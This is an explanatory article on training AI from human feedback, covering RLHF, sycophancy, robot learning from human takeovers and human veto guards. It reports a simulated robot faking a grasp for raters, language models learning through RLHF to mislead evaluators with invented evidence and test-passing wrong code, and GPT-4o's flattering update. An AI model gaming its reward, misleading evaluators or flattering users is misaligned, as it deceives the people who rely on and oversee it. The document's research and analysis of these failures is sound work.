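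Contractors took three to five seconds per answer, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that the labour for 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. They also found that a reward model trained on comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks than one trained on numerical scores, but neither was consistently better in the Atari games.

### Learning to look right

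OpenAI also described a failure in which a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object while raters watched through one camera. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. The reward model accurately predicted what the raters would approve. This is over-reliance on the human signal, where training teaches the agent to please the person instead of doing the task.

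Language models offer many more opportunities for this, because a wrong answer can look right in many ways. Developers train them with the same procedure, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The prompt is the situation, the answer is the action, and people compare answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether the training makes errors harder to spot. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, without knowing whether the model produced it before or after the training.

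| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; people's judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions; general preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs; passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were correct hardly more often than before. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and made more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read and that, even when incorrect, passed every test the evaluators thought of. The evaluators spent slightly more time on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they had not reduced their effort.

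In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found serious problems in the question-answering experiment. The reward model never received the story, so it could only reward arguments for sounding plausible. The model being trained received only the beginning, which was too little to work out the answer in roughly 86% to 88% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and higher reward no longer came with lower accuracy.

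This objection is strong against the size of the effect in the first two rows of the table, but weaker against the idea itself, which Chandna and colleagues accept. They re-ran one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. For the programs, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, but they did not repeat the training. Together, the experiments suggest that a model learns to persuade when plausible answers earn the same reward as true ones, which was also the problem with the robot hand.

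### Sycophancy and the withdrawn ChatGPT update

Chandna and colleagues also point out that the problem has already occurred in a real product, with ratings from users rather than hired raters. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. This behaviour is called sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user says or implies even when it is wrong or unwise. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

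According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes that had each looked beneficial. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes the user ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI called the fuller explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

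The same weakness affected the decision to release the model. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and in a small trial, users liked the new model. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. Users' approval in a trial is poor evidence that a model is good if people's approval has shaped the model. OpenAI has since said it will treat such problems as grounds to block a release, even when user trials look good.

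Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how a mild preference for agreement can become a strong habit. In an idealised version of the training,

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(k × reward)

where k measures how hard the training pushes for reward. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time before training, and the reward model gives agreeing answers 1 point more than correcting ones. With k = 1, the model will agree 40% of the time, and with k = 2, 65% of the time. If it agreed only 1% of the time to begin with, k = 1 would take it to just 2.7%, so a model that is already confident of the facts is less at risk.

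Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with a user above correctness. They wrote prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and used publicly available reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers to choose from grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others. Optimising for human preferences therefore makes a model more truthful on most of these prompts but less truthful on a large minority, which an average score could hide.

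Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer agreement. A rater may like an answer that sounds supportive, or may share the user's mistaken belief. If the second reason is important, models should be most sycophantic when they are trained on ratings from people who asked the questions themselves, such as ChatGPT's users. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested this conjecture.

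### How far the problem persists

Current models are still sycophantic, but how much depends heavily on the test. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models in longer conversations and found that they failed between 26.2% (Grok 4.6) and 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the sycophancy tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used simple probes, such as objecting to a correct answer to see if the model retracts it, and four recent models almost never failed. But one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted the user's framing half the time in a very small sample of personal conflicts where the user was at fault. A model that passes the simple tests may therefore still be sycophantic when the right answer is less clear.

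Developers have tried to reduce sycophancy during training. According to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 documentation describes a reward signal aimed at sycophancy, which the company introduced after the GPT-4o episode. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that models from around 2024 agreed with users much less often than earlier ones but gave many more neutral answers. Neutral answers are an improvement only when neutrality is appropriate, since a user with a false belief needs a correction.

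A simple instruction can also reduce sycophancy. When *FIGS* told the models to put accuracy first, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate fell from 27.4% to 3.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4% to 7.4%. But the models became colder and more paternalistic towards users who needed support. On tests for this opposite fault, failure rates rose from 0.9% to 15.5% for GPT-6 Astra and from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

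It is less clear how much harm sycophancy does. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions about matters like investments and charitable giving, some after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. Most of the 249 researchers they surveyed had expected the opposite. A deliberately more sycophantic version weakened this effect, and users found it less useful and less enjoyable. Across 102 other models, sycophancy showed no upward trend over time.

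These results are evidence that user ratings don't inevitably make models more and more flattering. They don't show that sycophancy is harmless, because the experiment covered only short conversations about set tasks, not months of personal advice to someone in distress.

### Keeping the reward tied to the task

The most direct remedy is to give raters the information they need. OpenAI fixed the grasping task by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the raters judge depth. For language models, the best evidence is that accuracy jumped to 72% when Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, although they gave them to a reward model rather than a person. The longer texts made training compute-intensive, with each run taking about three days on eight high-end processors. Better-informed human judgement also costs more. The correct answers in the story data set came from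 three to five people per question, working without a time limit, and Wen and colleagues consider that kind of judgement too expensive for large-scale training.

Developers can also keep asking for comparisons during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model learned only part of the task, because the early clips didn't show what the agent would do later. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so they played endless rallies. Fresh comparisons let raters see such behaviour and mark it down. But people have to be available for the whole run, and in one robot task progress was irregular because a contractor didn't keep to the usual schedule. Fresh comparisons also can't correct a mistake that the raters share, so raters shown new clips of the robot hand from the same camera angle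 would have approved of it again.

Another approach is to limit how far training can move the model from its starting point. Developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model's answers diverge from those of the original model. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, a stronger penalty means a smaller k. With k = 0.5, the model that began by agreeing with false claims 20% of the time would end at 29% instead of 40%. But the penalty restrains useful changes as much as harmful ones, and it does not reverse the direction of a biased reward.

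Shapira and colleagues therefore propose a more targeted penalty that applies only when the model agrees with a false claim. In the example, subtracting 1 point from such answers would cancel the bias exactly and keep agreement at 20%. They prove that this penalty changes the trained policy as little as possible while stopping sycophancy from rising, but they did not train a model with it. They cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a program picked the best of several answers. To apply the penalty, the developer needs a program that can recognise agreement, even when it is only implied, and the model may learn to exploit that program's mistakes.

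The last option is to reward something that a program can check. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on true correctness, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. This works only if the check is thorough. The programming model that learned to fool evaluators was also trained on a check, but it covered only the two easiest tests for each problem. The full set averaged 34 tests per problem, which people had written without a time limit. Developers can pay people to write thorough tests for code, but nobody knows how to write such a test for advice about a quarrel with a friend.

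## Training on takeovers

A human takeover gives an agent feedback on how well it did and an example of what it should have done instead, in the situations where it gets into trouble. A score or a comparison provides only the feedback.

Those situations matter because small mistakes compound. An agent that only copies demonstrations has seen only the situations a competent person gets into. One small error puts it in an unfamiliar situation, where it will probably make a larger one. According to *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), the amount of demonstration such an agent needs grows with the square of the task's length, so a task three times as long can take nine times as much. DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, lets the agent act and asks an expert for the right action in every situation the agent reaches. It needs only three times as many expert answers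 for a task three times as long. But people answer such questions badly. They can't feel how the machine would respond to their suggestions, so they react late and then overcorrect. Someone who takes over is driving the machine and feels its response at once.

Suppose a delivery robot is driving down a corridor. It drives well for eight steps, and the person supervising it does nothing. At step 9 it turns towards the wall. The person takes over for steps 10 to 12 and steers it back to the middle, while the policy keeps proposing to drive on towards the wall. An algorithm can learn from these twelve steps in at least six ways:

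| Learning rule | Steps 1–8, left alone | Step 9, just before the takeover | Steps 10–12, the takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | The task's reward | The task's reward | The task's reward, but training replays these steps more often |
| Imitation | Not used | Not used | Copy the person's action |
| Ranking | No verdict | No verdict | The person's action is worth 1, the robot's proposal −1 |
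| Penalty | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Silence as approval | Good enough | Bad | The person's action is better than any other |
| Bonus | The task's reward | The task's reward | The task's reward plus a bonus |

Experience and the bonus require a task reward. The other four rules work even when nobody has written one, and designers often combine several.

### Copying the correction

Imitation treats a takeover as a short demonstration. Training minimises

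loss = −log π(a_h | s)

averaged over the takeover steps. Here a_h is the person's action and π(a_h | s) is the probability that the policy gives it in situation s. If the policy gives the person's action a 10% chance, the loss is 2.3, and at 50% it is 0.7. For a policy that outputs a single action, the squared distance between the two actions does the same job. The usual point of comparison is HG-DAgger, a method from 2019 that adds the takeover steps to the demonstrations and retrains the policy on both.

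Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018), in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, taught a simulated drone to land on a small platform. They first trained the policy on demonstrations, then let it fly while a person held a joystick and took over whenever it strayed. The program retrained the policy on these corrections as they came in. For the same amount of human interaction, this policy landed more reliably than one trained on demonstrations alone, and it needed 32% less data on average.

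Takeovers also show which parts of a task are hard. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) notes that people tend to step in when a robot arm has difficulty entering a bottleneck and hand back control once the arm is through. Its algorithm therefore gives the takeover steps extra weight in the imitation loss.

Copying a human's corrections may teach a policy the wrong thing, even when each correction is the best response at the time. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment instead of learning to avoid such situations. Spencer and colleagues show mathematically that a policy can copy the recoveries almost perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the need for them.

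Copying also causes problems when a task has several solutions. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that their trained robots often preferred different actions from the ones their supervisors had shown, although both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. For instance, the robot may grasp an object from the left and the supervisor from the right, and a policy trained towards both grasps may do neither properly.

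### Learning from the decision to step in

A takeover is also a verdict on the agent. If the policy keeps running while the person is in control, the program knows at each takeover step what the person did and what the agent would have done. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, train the critic on this pair with

loss = (Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)²

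where a_n is the agent's proposal. The loss is zero when the critic gives the person's action a value of 1 and the agent's proposal a value of −1. These are proxy values, which stand in for a reward that nobody has written.

This loss covers only the takeover steps. Peng and colleagues extend the values to the other steps with the ordinary critic update, leaving out the reward. The update moves Q(s, a) towards γ times the value of the best action in the next situation. With γ = 0.99, an action that leads to a situation where the person showed a good move gets a value of 0.99. The policy then learns to choose actions with high values, and an imitation term keeps it close to the person's behaviour. But in the corridor, the turn towards the wall at step 9 also led to such a situation, so it can get a value of 0.99.

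RLIF, the method of Luo and colleagues, penalises step 9. It gives a reward of −1 for the agent's last action before a takeover and 0 for every other action, then trains the agent with an ordinary off-policy algorithm. With γ = 0.99, the critic learns a value of −1 for the turn towards the wall and −0.99 for the move before it. A move ten steps earlier has a value of about −0.90 if the policy would go on to make the same mistake. The policy therefore learns to avoid the whole approach to the wall. Adding 1 to every reward would lead to the same policy, so the agent is in effect rewarded for each step it completes without a takeover.

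The supervisor only has to recognise a bad situation, which is often easier than recovering from it. Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated humans at three levels of skill. Each simulated human used a separate critic to decide when to step in, so it could recognise a bad action even when its own control was poor. In the table, 100 is the score of a reference expert, and each figure is the average over the three levels.

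| Simulated task | RLIF, takeovers at bad actions | RLIF, takeovers at random | Best imitation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 78 | 35 | 54 |
| Walking on two legs | 104 | 67 | 67 |
| Hopping on one leg | 109 | 91 | 65 |

When the walking expert scored only about 20, RLIF still reached 103, while the methods that copied the expert's corrections reached at most about 20. The column for random takeovers shows how much the results depend on when takeovers happen. Results also got worse when Luo and colleagues gave the simulated human a less accurate critic for deciding when to step in.

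They also prove a bound on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best possible one:

shortfall ≤ min(J, C) + δε/(1 − γ)

C is the shortfall of the person's own control, and J is the shortfall of the standard by which the person judges the agent. The last term depends on δ, which measures how bad an action must be before the person steps in, and on ε, which measures how often the policy disagrees with the person. For DAgger, the bound is C plus the same last term. Suppose the best possible total reward is 100, and a person could earn 60 at the controls but judges the agent by a standard worth 95. Then C is 40 and J is 5, so RLIF has a much better guarantee. The proof assumes that the person steps in when an action is bad by that standard.

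Teegavarapu and colleagues found that in practice people mostly wait to take over until the robot has stopped making progress, so the penalty may fall on a harmless action some time after the actual mistake. But this habit also means the robot can't avoid penalties by standing still, as it could with a supervisor who reacts only to bad actions.

RLIF has also worked with a human operator on a real robot arm. After 20 minutes, including resets and computing, it succeeded 100% of the time at fitting a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success. Writing a reward by hand would be especially hard for the cloth, because a program would have to measure how unfolded it is.

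### Treating silence as approval

In the corridor, RLIF gives steps 1 to 8 a reward of 0, the same as the person's own steps. Spencer and colleagues argue that these steps contain information too, because a supervisor who does nothing is accepting what the agent does. Their method learns a cost C(s, a), where a cost above zero means that the person would step in. It has a separate loss for each kind of step:

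- for a step that the person left alone, max(0, C(s, a))
- for a step shortly before a takeover, max(0, −C(s, a))
- for a takeover step, the sum of max(0, C(s, a_h) − C(s, a′)) over all other actions a′

If the robot drives straight at step 3 and the model gives this a cost of 0.4, the loss is 0.4 and training lowers the cost. Once the cost is below zero, the loss is zero and training stops lowering it. The approval therefore means only that the step was good enough, not necessarily the best. For the turn towards the wall, training raises the cost until it is above zero. The third loss is a form of imitation, because it trains the model to give the person's action a lower cost than the alternatives.

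Spencer and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car that chose among 64 short paths. They marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. The car learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples, or about one minute of expert control. In simulation, their method needed less expert control than HG-DAgger, which uses only the corrections, so the periods when the expert did not intervene did add information. But the car scored paths with a weighted sum of a handful of hand-picked features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and training only had to find the weights. One minute would hardly be enough for a deep network that starts from camera images.

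*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) replaces the fixed labels with a statistical model of when a person intervenes. The model accounts for what the person would do and what they expect the robot to do, so the program learns something about the robot's action both when the person takes over and when they don't. Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the method in simulation, on a real robot arm and in a study with human participants, and they report that a handful of takeovers is enough to learn a policy.

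The absence of a takeover signals approval only if the supervisor is watching. If the supervisor looks away for a minute, the program still counts everything the robot does in that minute as approved. RLIF has the same weakness, since it also treats a step without a takeover as harmless.

### HIL-SERL step by step

The best-known results from training on takeovers come from HIL-SERL, the system with which Luo and colleagues taught a robot to plug in a USB cable. Jianlan Luo led both this project and RLIF, but HIL-SERL takes a simpler approach to takeovers. It treats them as experience and judges them by the task's reward. The procedure is as follows:

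1. The team chooses cameras, often on the robot's wrist, and crops the pictures to the part that matters.
2. An operator steers the robot through the task about ten times and presses a button when the task is complete. In about five minutes, this produces around 200 pictures of success and 1,000 of anything else. A classifier, a network that sorts pictures into these two groups, learns to recognise success. From then on, the agent receives a reward when the classifier detects success and nothing otherwise.
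3. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the program stores them in a demonstration buffer.
4. The robot starts to practise, making ten decisions a second. The operator watches and can take over at any moment with a 3D mouse.
5. The program stores every step of this practice in a second buffer. It also copies the takeover steps into the demonstration buffer.
6. Each training batch takes half of its steps from each buffer.
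7. The operator steps in often at first, then less often and more briefly as the policy improves.

Equal sampling gives the person's steps a lot of influence. Suppose the demonstration buffer holds 4,000 steps by the end of training and the practice buffer holds 32,000. Training then replays a demonstration step eight times as often as one of the agent's own steps, and a takeover step nine times as often because it is in both buffers.

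HIL-SERL has no imitation term, however, so the person's actions affect the policy only through the critic. If the robot later finds a better correction than the person's, the policy can adopt it. Luo and colleagues found that the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. They warn against long takeovers that end in success, because these make the critic overestimate the value of the situations that preceded them.

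The classifier is the weak point in this procedure. Its accuracy was between 95% and 99%, depending on the task. If it labels a half-inserted memory card as a success, the agent will learn to insert cards only halfway, much as OpenAI's simulated robot learned to hold its hand in front of the object. The operators therefore recorded extra examples of images that the classifier got wrong.

### The results and what produced them

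Luo and colleagues tested HIL-SERL 100 times on each of twelve tasks, and it succeeded every time. The imitation policies they trained for comparison succeeded 49.7% of the time on average. For ten of the tasks, they trained these policies with HG-DAgger, using the same number of episodes and about as many takeovers as for HIL-SERL. The table shows eight of the twelve tasks.

| Task | HIL-SERL's training time | Success of imitation | Seconds per attempt, imitation | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL |
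|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a cable into a holder | 1.25 hours | 95% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Installing a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Fitting a car dashboard with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 hours | 26% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
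| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | – | – |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 9.1 | 7.2 |

The paper's summary gives a training time of 1 to 2.5 hours, which is right for eleven of the tasks, but the timing belt took six hours. Two arms have to thread this flexible loop over two pulleys while adjusting a tensioner, so training time may rise quickly when objects bend and arms have to coordinate. The times include pauses and resets. In the memory card task, for example, the robot moved for about 53 minutes (32,000 steps) out of an hour and a half.

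HIL-SERL was also 1.8 times as fast as imitation, taking 5.4 seconds per attempt compared with 9.6. It was faster because discounting makes a success worth less the later it comes. In the memory card task, the discount factor γ was 0.97 and the robot made ten decisions a second, so at the first move, a success after 4.8 seconds was worth nearly three times as much as one after 8.3 seconds. Imitation learning doesn't reward speed, so an imitation policy copies the person's pace, including the hesitations. Luo and colleagues call their robot's speed superhuman, but they compare it with imitation policies, not people.

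Some of these results are not evidence for takeovers. In the Jenga task, the robot cracks a whip at the tower. Each attempt lasts at most two seconds, so live corrections were impractical. The agent learned from 30 demonstrations and its own practice, and a person marked each attempt as a success or failure afterwards. Taking over was also hard in another fast task, flipping an object in a pan.

For three tasks, Luo and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

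| Training method | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flipping an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation of 200 demonstrations | 12% | 35% | 46% |
| Imitation with takeovers | 29% | 41% | – |
| Reinforcement learning with 200 demonstrations | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| HIL-SERL: reinforcement learning with 20 demonstrations and, where practical, takeovers | 100% | 100% | 100% |

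The comparison between the last two rows is the best evidence for takeovers. Even with ten times as many demonstrations, the agent without takeovers failed half of the time with the memory card and every time with the dashboard. Imitation with takeovers also did badly on both tasks, but combining takeovers with practice for a reward worked. For flipping, demonstrations and practice were enough. Luo and colleagues didn't test takeovers without any demonstrations, so it is unclear whether the initial 20 are necessary.

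As expected, the robot also did more of the work itself as HIL-SERL training progressed, and the takeover rate fell to zero by the end. The rate didn't fall consistently with HG-DAgger.

### How much a perfect score proves

A success rate of 100% doesn't mean that the robot never fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 26%, a robot would still get through ten tests without a failure about 5% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, ten successes in ten tests therefore can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 26%. The general formula for this upper bound is

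p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

and for larger numbers of tests it is close to 3/n.

| Tests, all successful | Highest failure rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to only one HIL-SERL result, the assembly of a whole IKEA shelf, which chains three of the trained policies together. Luo and colleagues ran the assembly ten times because it takes so long, and allowed each policy two attempts at its part. Imitation completed the shelf once in ten tries, so HIL-SERL is clearly better, but its reliability on the whole shelf is uncertain.

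The other scores come from 100 tests each, which puts the bound on the failure rate at 3%. That is impressive for a laboratory, but a factory that inserts 1,000 memory cards a day could still see 30 failures daily. There were no failures in the 1,200 tests across all twelve tasks, so the average failure rate is probably below 0.25%. This doesn't tighten the bound for any particular task, because any failures could all come from one task.

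These bounds also assume that future conditions resemble the tests. Luo and colleagues varied the starting position of the memory card by 4 centimetres and 6 degrees, and they didn't vary the robot's starting position when it passed objects between its arms. They showed that the policies can cope with some surprises. For example, the robot inserted a memory card while someone moved the motherboard, and it picked up a part again after someone forced its gripper open. But they give no success rates for these examples, and they say they did not randomise extensively or test the robot in unstructured surroundings. All the figures come from the inventors' laboratory.

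A claim of 100% success is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests it covers, how much the conditions varied between them and whether the robot could try again after a failure.

### Cars and mobile robots

Driving seems well suited to takeovers because most adults can drive and a steering wheel is a natural way to intervene. However, most of the evidence comes from simulators.

In *Toward Human-in-the-loop AI*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2023) had 40 people guide a simulated car as it learned to change lanes and overtake. Participants sat at a steering wheel in front of three monitors and could take full control whenever they thought it necessary. The experiments compared continuous with occasional guidance, and participants with different levels of driving experience and skill at the task. The trained policies then drove in five other scenarios. The paper appears to be the journal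 version of *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, so the two should count as one piece of evidence that human guidance improves training.

Their method, Hug-DRL, combines the critic with an imitation term, like the algorithm of Arabneydi and colleagues, but sets the weight of that term automatically. The weight is zero if the critic rates the person's action no higher than the policy's own, and otherwise rises exponentially with the difference. It also shrinks by a constant factor with every episode, so that the person's influence fades. With a factor of 0.99, this decay would reduce the weight to 37% after 100 episodes.

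Wu and colleagues say participants need no particular expertise because of this filter. But the filter relies on the critic, which has learned very little about driving early in training, when the agent needs the most help. The filter may then reject good advice or accept bad advice.

Peng and colleagues developed their proxy-value method from a series of simulator studies and tested it first in a simulator. The supervisor was a program that had practised for 20 million steps and reached its destination about 80% of the time. It took over whenever the agent chose an action that the program would have been very unlikely to choose. Within 40,000 steps, agents with a supervisor made clear progress, while those trained by standard reinforcement learning learned hardly anything useful. Agents trained with the new method completed more drives and needed less help than those trained with Expert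 Intervention Learning. The new method's main advantage over the group's previous one was that it needed fewer takeovers.

Peng and colleagues then trained real robots, one with four legs and the other a wheeled delivery robot. Each task took 2,000 steps of practice, or about seven minutes of supervision, and the whole training run finished within 15 minutes. In one task, the delivery robot drove along a corridor using only its camera and depth images. The team tested each skill 20 times and compared the results with those of a policy that imitated about 2,000 steps of demonstrations.

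| Skill in the corridor | Imitation of demonstrations | Training with takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Driving straight | 25% | 100% |
| Avoiding fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Avoiding a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Stopping when someone suddenly appears | 60% | 100% |

In a second task, the robots followed a person around an empty car park. The four-legged robot succeeded in every test, including sharp turns that nobody had shown it during training. The imitation policy failed on those turns every time, probably because the demonstrations rarely included moments when the person was out of view, whereas a robot that practises loses sight of people and needs a correction.

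These are good results for a quarter of an hour, but they leave doubts about safety. Twenty successful emergency stops in 20 tests are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, and the robot failed two of its 20 tests with a walking person. On the real robots, Peng and colleagues compared their method only with imitation of demonstrations, so the results support training with takeovers in general but can't show whether ranking works better than the other learning rules.

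There is little evidence from real roads. Peng and colleagues mention two earlier tests on real vehicles. HG-DAgger drove a vehicle along a straight road, and Expert Intervention Learning drove the model car around a rectangular track. In both tests, the policy received a few numbers for position and speed rather than camera images. The studies in this section are evidence that takeovers speed up learning in simulators and on small, slow robots. They provide little evidence about a full-sized car in traffic, where a takeover that comes half a second late can result in a collision.

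### Takeovers for large robot models

HIL-SERL trains a small network from scratch for every new task. Many robot developers now start instead from a vision-language-action model, a large network already trained on recordings of many tasks. It turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Such models still fail in situations their training data doesn't cover, and takeovers are one way to correct them.

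Teegavarapu and colleagues did this in 2026 with the last rule in the corridor table, the bonus. Their method, Q-OIL, adds a fixed bonus b to the reward for each takeover step, which encourages the policy to explore what the person did without forcing it to copy the person exactly. It uses two critics with these targets:

task critic: r + γQ_task(s′, π(s′))

optimistic critic: r + b + γQ_task(s′, π(s′))

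The bonus b is zero on steps without a takeover. The policy learns mainly from the optimistic critic, with an imitation term for the takeover steps. Both targets use the task critic to estimate future reward, which keeps the bonus on the takeover steps. With a single critic, the bonus would spread back to step 9, and the robot in the corridor would learn to turn towards the wall to be rescued. As takeovers become rarer, fewer steps in each batch have a bonus, so the policy gradually returns to learning from the task's own reward.

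Q-OIL's rule and RLIF's penalty for takeovers apply to different steps, so they don't conflict. RLIF lowers the value of the agent's move that led to the takeover, and Q-OIL raises the value of the person's moves during it.

Teegavarapu and colleagues report that Q-OIL had success rates 10% to 50% higher than those of competing methods in simulation and on real robots. They also report that it improved pretrained vision-language-action models on two tasks for two-armed robots.

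Small policies could also help train large ones. Luo and colleagues suggest recording successful runs of finished HIL-SERL policies, then training a general model on the recordings. A few hours of human supervision per task could then yield as many good recordings as the robot has time to make. Luo and colleagues haven't tried this yet, and the recordings would cover only the narrow range of conditions in which each small policy works.

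## Preventing damage while the agent learns

A person usually takes over only after the agent has begun to go wrong. That is soon enough when a delivery robot drifts towards a wall, but not when a single movement can bend the contacts of a plug or injure somebody. In those cases, something has to stop the harmful action before the machine carries it out.

A penalty in the reward can't prevent the first harmful action, because an agent that learns by trial and error finds out that an action is harmful by taking it, or one much like it, and receiving the penalty. If a designer sets a reward of −1,000 for hitting a person, no step in the replay buffer contains that number until the first collision. Until then, the critic's estimates are the same as they would be without the penalty, however large it is.

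Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, considered two ways around this problem and found both incomplete. Demonstrations give the agent a safer start, but it will still stray from what the demonstrator did, and later trial and error can bring back harmful actions. Accidents in a simulator do no harm, but people are hard to simulate, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people. They therefore let a person veto each action.

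### A person's vetoes and a program that copies them

They tested this on three Atari games. At each step, the person saw the screen and the agent's proposed action. If the action would have led to a catastrophe, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. The program stored every situation and proposed action, with a label for whether the person had blocked the action.

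After about 4.5 hours, a classifier trained on these labels took over the vetoes from the person, and the agent practised for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed. The classifier gives each proposed action a danger score and blocks those above a threshold. Saunders and colleagues set the threshold low because a missed catastrophe is worse than a false alarm. But too low a threshold blocks so many harmless actions that the agent can't learn the game, so they suggest starting very low and raising it until the agent can learn.

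| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | What the guard did instead | Result with the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | Moved the paddle up | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | Made the same move without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Made the agent choose again | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

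Without a guard, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The guarded agents still learned to play well. In Pong, the same classifier protected agents with other designs, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

In Road Runner, the guard reduced deaths from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000, a rate still far too high for a car. An earlier version was much worse because the classifier failed on situations unlike its training examples. Saunders and colleagues found wrong labels among its 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the classifier, which cut deaths by a factor of 20. Anyone who trains a guard this way should probably check the existing labels before collecting more.

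The conditions were favourable. The researchers chose catastrophes that a player can still avoid at the last moment, so the person overseeing the agent needed no skill at the game. They also slowed the games down, whereas a person overseeing a moving car would have to react in real time. Two of the researchers did the vetoing themselves.

### Why the guard has to stay

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received penalties for catastrophes but had nothing to block their actions once the person had left. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without any oversight, but the rate didn't fall to zero in any of the three games. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a whole episode, so the remaining catastrophes in those games weren't due to too small a penalty.

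In Pong, forgetting caused the guarded agent to keep attempting the forbidden move after it had mastered the game. It did so about once in 80 episodes while it continued to learn, and about once in 330 when the researchers switched learning off. With learning off and the agent always choosing its most probable action, it never attempted the move. An agent that has learned to stay away from the bottom of the screen no longer experiences the penalty, but its network keeps changing as it learns other things. The probability the agent gave the forbidden move varied between one in a billion and 30%.

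A permanent guard makes this forgetting harmless by blocking the occasional relapse. Before removing the guard, a team should at least stop training and then test the policy it will deploy.

### What it costs to train a guard

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour with a simple formula:

labour = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed
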